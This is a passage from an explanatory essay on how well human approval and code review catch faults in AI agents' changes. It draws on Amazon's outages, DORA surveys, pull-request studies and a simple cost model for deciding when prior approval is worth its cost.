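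In the second episode, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, also reported a new rule from a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

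Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" during which engineers changing 335 critical retail systems had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the rule applied to everyone who changed those systems, whether or not they used AI. But it doesn't explain the sentence the Financial Times attributed to Treadwell, so it remains uncertain whether Amazon ever applied the senior sign-off rule.

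The broader rule would also be easier to enforce. A company can tell which system a change affects, but it often relies on the engineer to say whether AI helped. If AI assistance means an extra wait, some engineers will stop mentioning it. By Amazon's account, a person made the change in the wiki incident after reading bad advice, so a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied. A senior engineer might have recognized that the wiki was out of date, but only if the request showed where the advice came from.

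Amazon's statements give no failure figures from before or after either rule. A drop in outages would have been hard to attribute to a rule, because a week with four severe incidents would probably have been followed by better weeks without one. The demand on staff is easier to foresee. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, pointed out that mandatory review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg puts the cuts at roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January.

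### DORA's surveys of AI use

DORA, the research group behind the later DevOps surveys, now focuses its annual survey on AI. Google Cloud (2025) reported that among nearly 5,000 respondents, greater use of AI was associated with less stable software delivery. It was also associated with higher throughput for the first time, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*. The previous year's survey had linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. TechTarget explains that DORA measured the effects differently in 2025, so their sizes aren't comparable, though the association with throughput did change from negative to positive.

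According to DORA, AI speeds up the writing of software, which exposes weaknesses later in the development process. Without strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback, more changes lead to more instability. That explanation is plausible, but the survey is no better than earlier ones at separating cause from effect. It also relates stability to AI use, not to how teams approve AI's changes, so it can't show whether more approval would have helped.

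DORA's later work treats review both as a bottleneck and as a necessity. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Harvey, DORA's lead, argues that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. But *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises a May 2026 DORA report as warning that companies without strong reviews, clear workflows and mature platforms amplify chaos when they adopt AI. A company could follow both by making reviews quick and close to the work. Neither source gives a catch rate for any kind of approval.

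### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to study code review among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging adds it to the shared code. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

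Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and accounted for wider trends by looking at coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5.

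Because the company also had more developers, its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If the higher percentages describe early 2025, every 100 pull requests then correspond to the following numbers in April 2026.

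| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the percentage fell. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so this increase alone doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. A clearer change is the ninefold rise in the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed, shown in the last row.

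Reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't become a larger share of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review became much less common without a visible rise in failures, which at first sight supports the DevOps case against relying on approval.

But the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review also rose, from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. If it chose the safest changes for this, human reviewers may still have been catching faults in the others. He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts misses many defects, incidents and problems that make code harder to maintain. For example, an engineer may repair a fault with a new change, which leaves no revert. And although the share of changes reverted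 held steady, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories, so few other companies should expect the same gain in output. In its older repositories, the estimated gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

### Who reviews AI's code in public projects

The pattern is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author gave at least one formal review. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use were reviewed. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor,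 so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests. So agents can't explain the whole gap between these contributors and everyone else, though they may have widened it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved work from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members, while the pattern was reversed for code written without AI. This is worrying if newcomers rely on AI because they don't know the code. The difference may also arise because newcomers used AI for small, safe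 tasks, and the paper calls for research into how tasks differ between the groups.

### How often people approve what agents propose

Published approval rates for AI's work vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, each covering a single action. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85% as AI took over writing them.

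ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from LinearB, which sells software for managing development work. In a study of 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations, the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Weaker organisations merged 37% of agents' pull requests in that time.

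Low approval rates at the weaker organisations may come from neglect rather than stricter reviewers. A pull request still unmerged after 30 days may have been rejected, but its author may also have abandoned it, or it may still be waiting. ETN notes that an agent's change often has no clear owner to see it through review. Reviewers may also approve changes out of habit, which raises the approval rate.

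A high approval rate is also hard to interpret because, as with the change advisory boards in the FCA's review, it may mean that approvers are careless or that few requests are bad. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of how well approval catches errors than any of these rates.

### From 20 requests a day to 400

How well approval works depends as much on the number of requests as on the reviewers' care. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reports figures from the code-hosting service GitHub showing that agents started over 40% of pull requests by October 2026, up from 17% in March.

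Suppose one reviewer in a network team handles 20 requests a day and spends 10 minutes on each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. As in the opening section's example, 4% of requests are bad and the reviewer catches half of those. The company then introduces agents, and requests rise to 400 a day, 16 of them bad.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Time per reviewed request | Bad requests stopped per day |
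|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 as before | 20 | 10 minutes | 8 |
| One person reviews all 400 | 1 | 30 seconds | 1.6, if the catch rate falls to 10% |
| One person reviews 20 chosen by lot, and the rest pass | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.4 |
| One person reviews the 20 riskiest, and the rest pass | 1 | 10 minutes | 2.1, if the selection finds 26% of the bad requests |

Meta's best risk model achieved the 26% when it selected 5% of code changes. A company with a new firewall agent would have far fewer past incidents to train a model on and may do much worse. The 10% is a guess, and if a 30-second look caught more than about 13% of bad requests, reading everything quickly would stop more of them than studying the riskiest 20. But this comparison gives all bad requests equal weight, and a good selection would also favour those that could do the most damage.

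If the company keeps one reviewer and fully reviews every request, the queue grows by 380 requests a day. After a five-day week, 1,900 are waiting, enough to occupy the reviewer for 95 working days. In practice, the company would soon hire reviewers, shorten the reviews or approve more changes in advance. If 360 of the 400 requests fitted a pre-approved pattern, two reviewers could handle the remaining 40.

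The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on automated review, which takes little staff time but may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advises companies to assess their review capacity before expanding their use of agents, and warns against "human in the loop theater", in which approval becomes a ritual.

### Whether the DevOps finding carries over

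The DevOps surveys linked external approval to slower delivery but not to fewer failed changes, although they measured failures poorly. Several conditions that could explain that result also exist with agents. An approver far from the work knows only what the request contains, and an agent can send far more requests than people can read carefully. Delays already appear in LinearB's data, where agents' code changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after controlling for author, date and size.

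Large changes recur too, but for a partly different reason. LinearB reports that AI-assisted pull requests are 2.6 times larger than those people write alone, though ETN's account applies this figure only to large changes. DORA argued in 2019 that changes pile up into large releases while they wait for approval. An agent's change can be large before the wait begins, because writing more code takes an agent little extra work. A company could therefore keep its approval process and tell its agents to submit smaller changes, although this would increase the number of requests. Waiting can still waste work, because if an agent builds five changes on top of an unapproved one, a refusal may make all six useless.

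Only some steps of the older argument have been checked on changes made by AI.

| Step | Evidence from before agents | Evidence from changes made by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval adds waiting | Teams with external approval delivered more slowly | AI's code changes wait longer for review than people's |
| Waiting makes changes larger | DORA reported this in 2019 | AI's changes are larger, but the cause may be the tool |
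| Larger changes fail more often | DORA reported this in 2019 | At one company, changes grew larger but reverts didn't become more common |
| External approvers prevent few failures | Fail rates showed no clear link with external approval | The studies above don't compare similar changes with and without external approval |

All the evidence in the right-hand column concerns code, which usually passes through tests and version control before it reaches customers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, reports that success rates for automated checks of teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, though most teams weren't delivering any faster. Extending the DevOps finding to an agent that pays invoices or deletes customer records is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

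DevOps teams rely on tests and fast repair, but an agent may act where no test exists and nobody can undo the result. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", the extent of the damage if it goes wrong. A simple calculation makes this more exact. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from a bad action that goes ahead, and *r* the cost of one review, including the delay. Leaving aside good requests that the reviewer wrongly stops, prior approval is worth its cost if

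$$b \times c \times L > r$$

If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review costs €10, approval pays for itself when a bad action would cost more than €2,000. A broken web page that an engineer can restore in five minutes may well cost less. A €20,000 payment to a fraudster, which the bank can't recover, costs ten times that threshold. Fast repair reduces *L*, so it can replace approval for the web page but not for the payment.

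The reported deletion at AWS falls between these cases. The engineers could restore the service, but it took them 13 hours, according to the Financial Times, and a colleague could have questioned the deletion in a minute. High stakes justify requiring a review, but reviewers can still miss mistakes. Three people reviewed the procedure that cut off emergency calls at Optus, and none noticed the missing step. A company that requires approval for payments still has to test whether its approvers catch bad ones, for instance by planting a few false invoices.

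Many people who approve agents' actions are also closer to the work than the distant approvers the surveys asked about. A purchasing manager who ordered a machine knows the supplier, the agreed price and whether the machine has arrived, so she may be better placed to judge the invoice than any engineer or automated test. The engineer who gave an agent its task is close to the work too, but she isn't independent and may share the agent's wrong diagnosis.

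Peer review also changes when an agent writes the code. When a person writes it, the author has already thought it through before a colleague reviews it. If an engineer submits an agent's work without reading it, the reviewer is the first person to examine it and can't count on the engineer to explain the agent's choices. The reviewer may need more time per line, while the number of changes is also rising.

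Companies therefore have reason to choose approvers by what they know about the case. The sign-off rule reported at Amazon would have chosen them by seniority, which helps only if the senior engineer also knows the affected system. The engineer responsible for the database would be a better choice to approve the agent's firewall rule in the opening example, because that engineer knows which machines should connect to the database.
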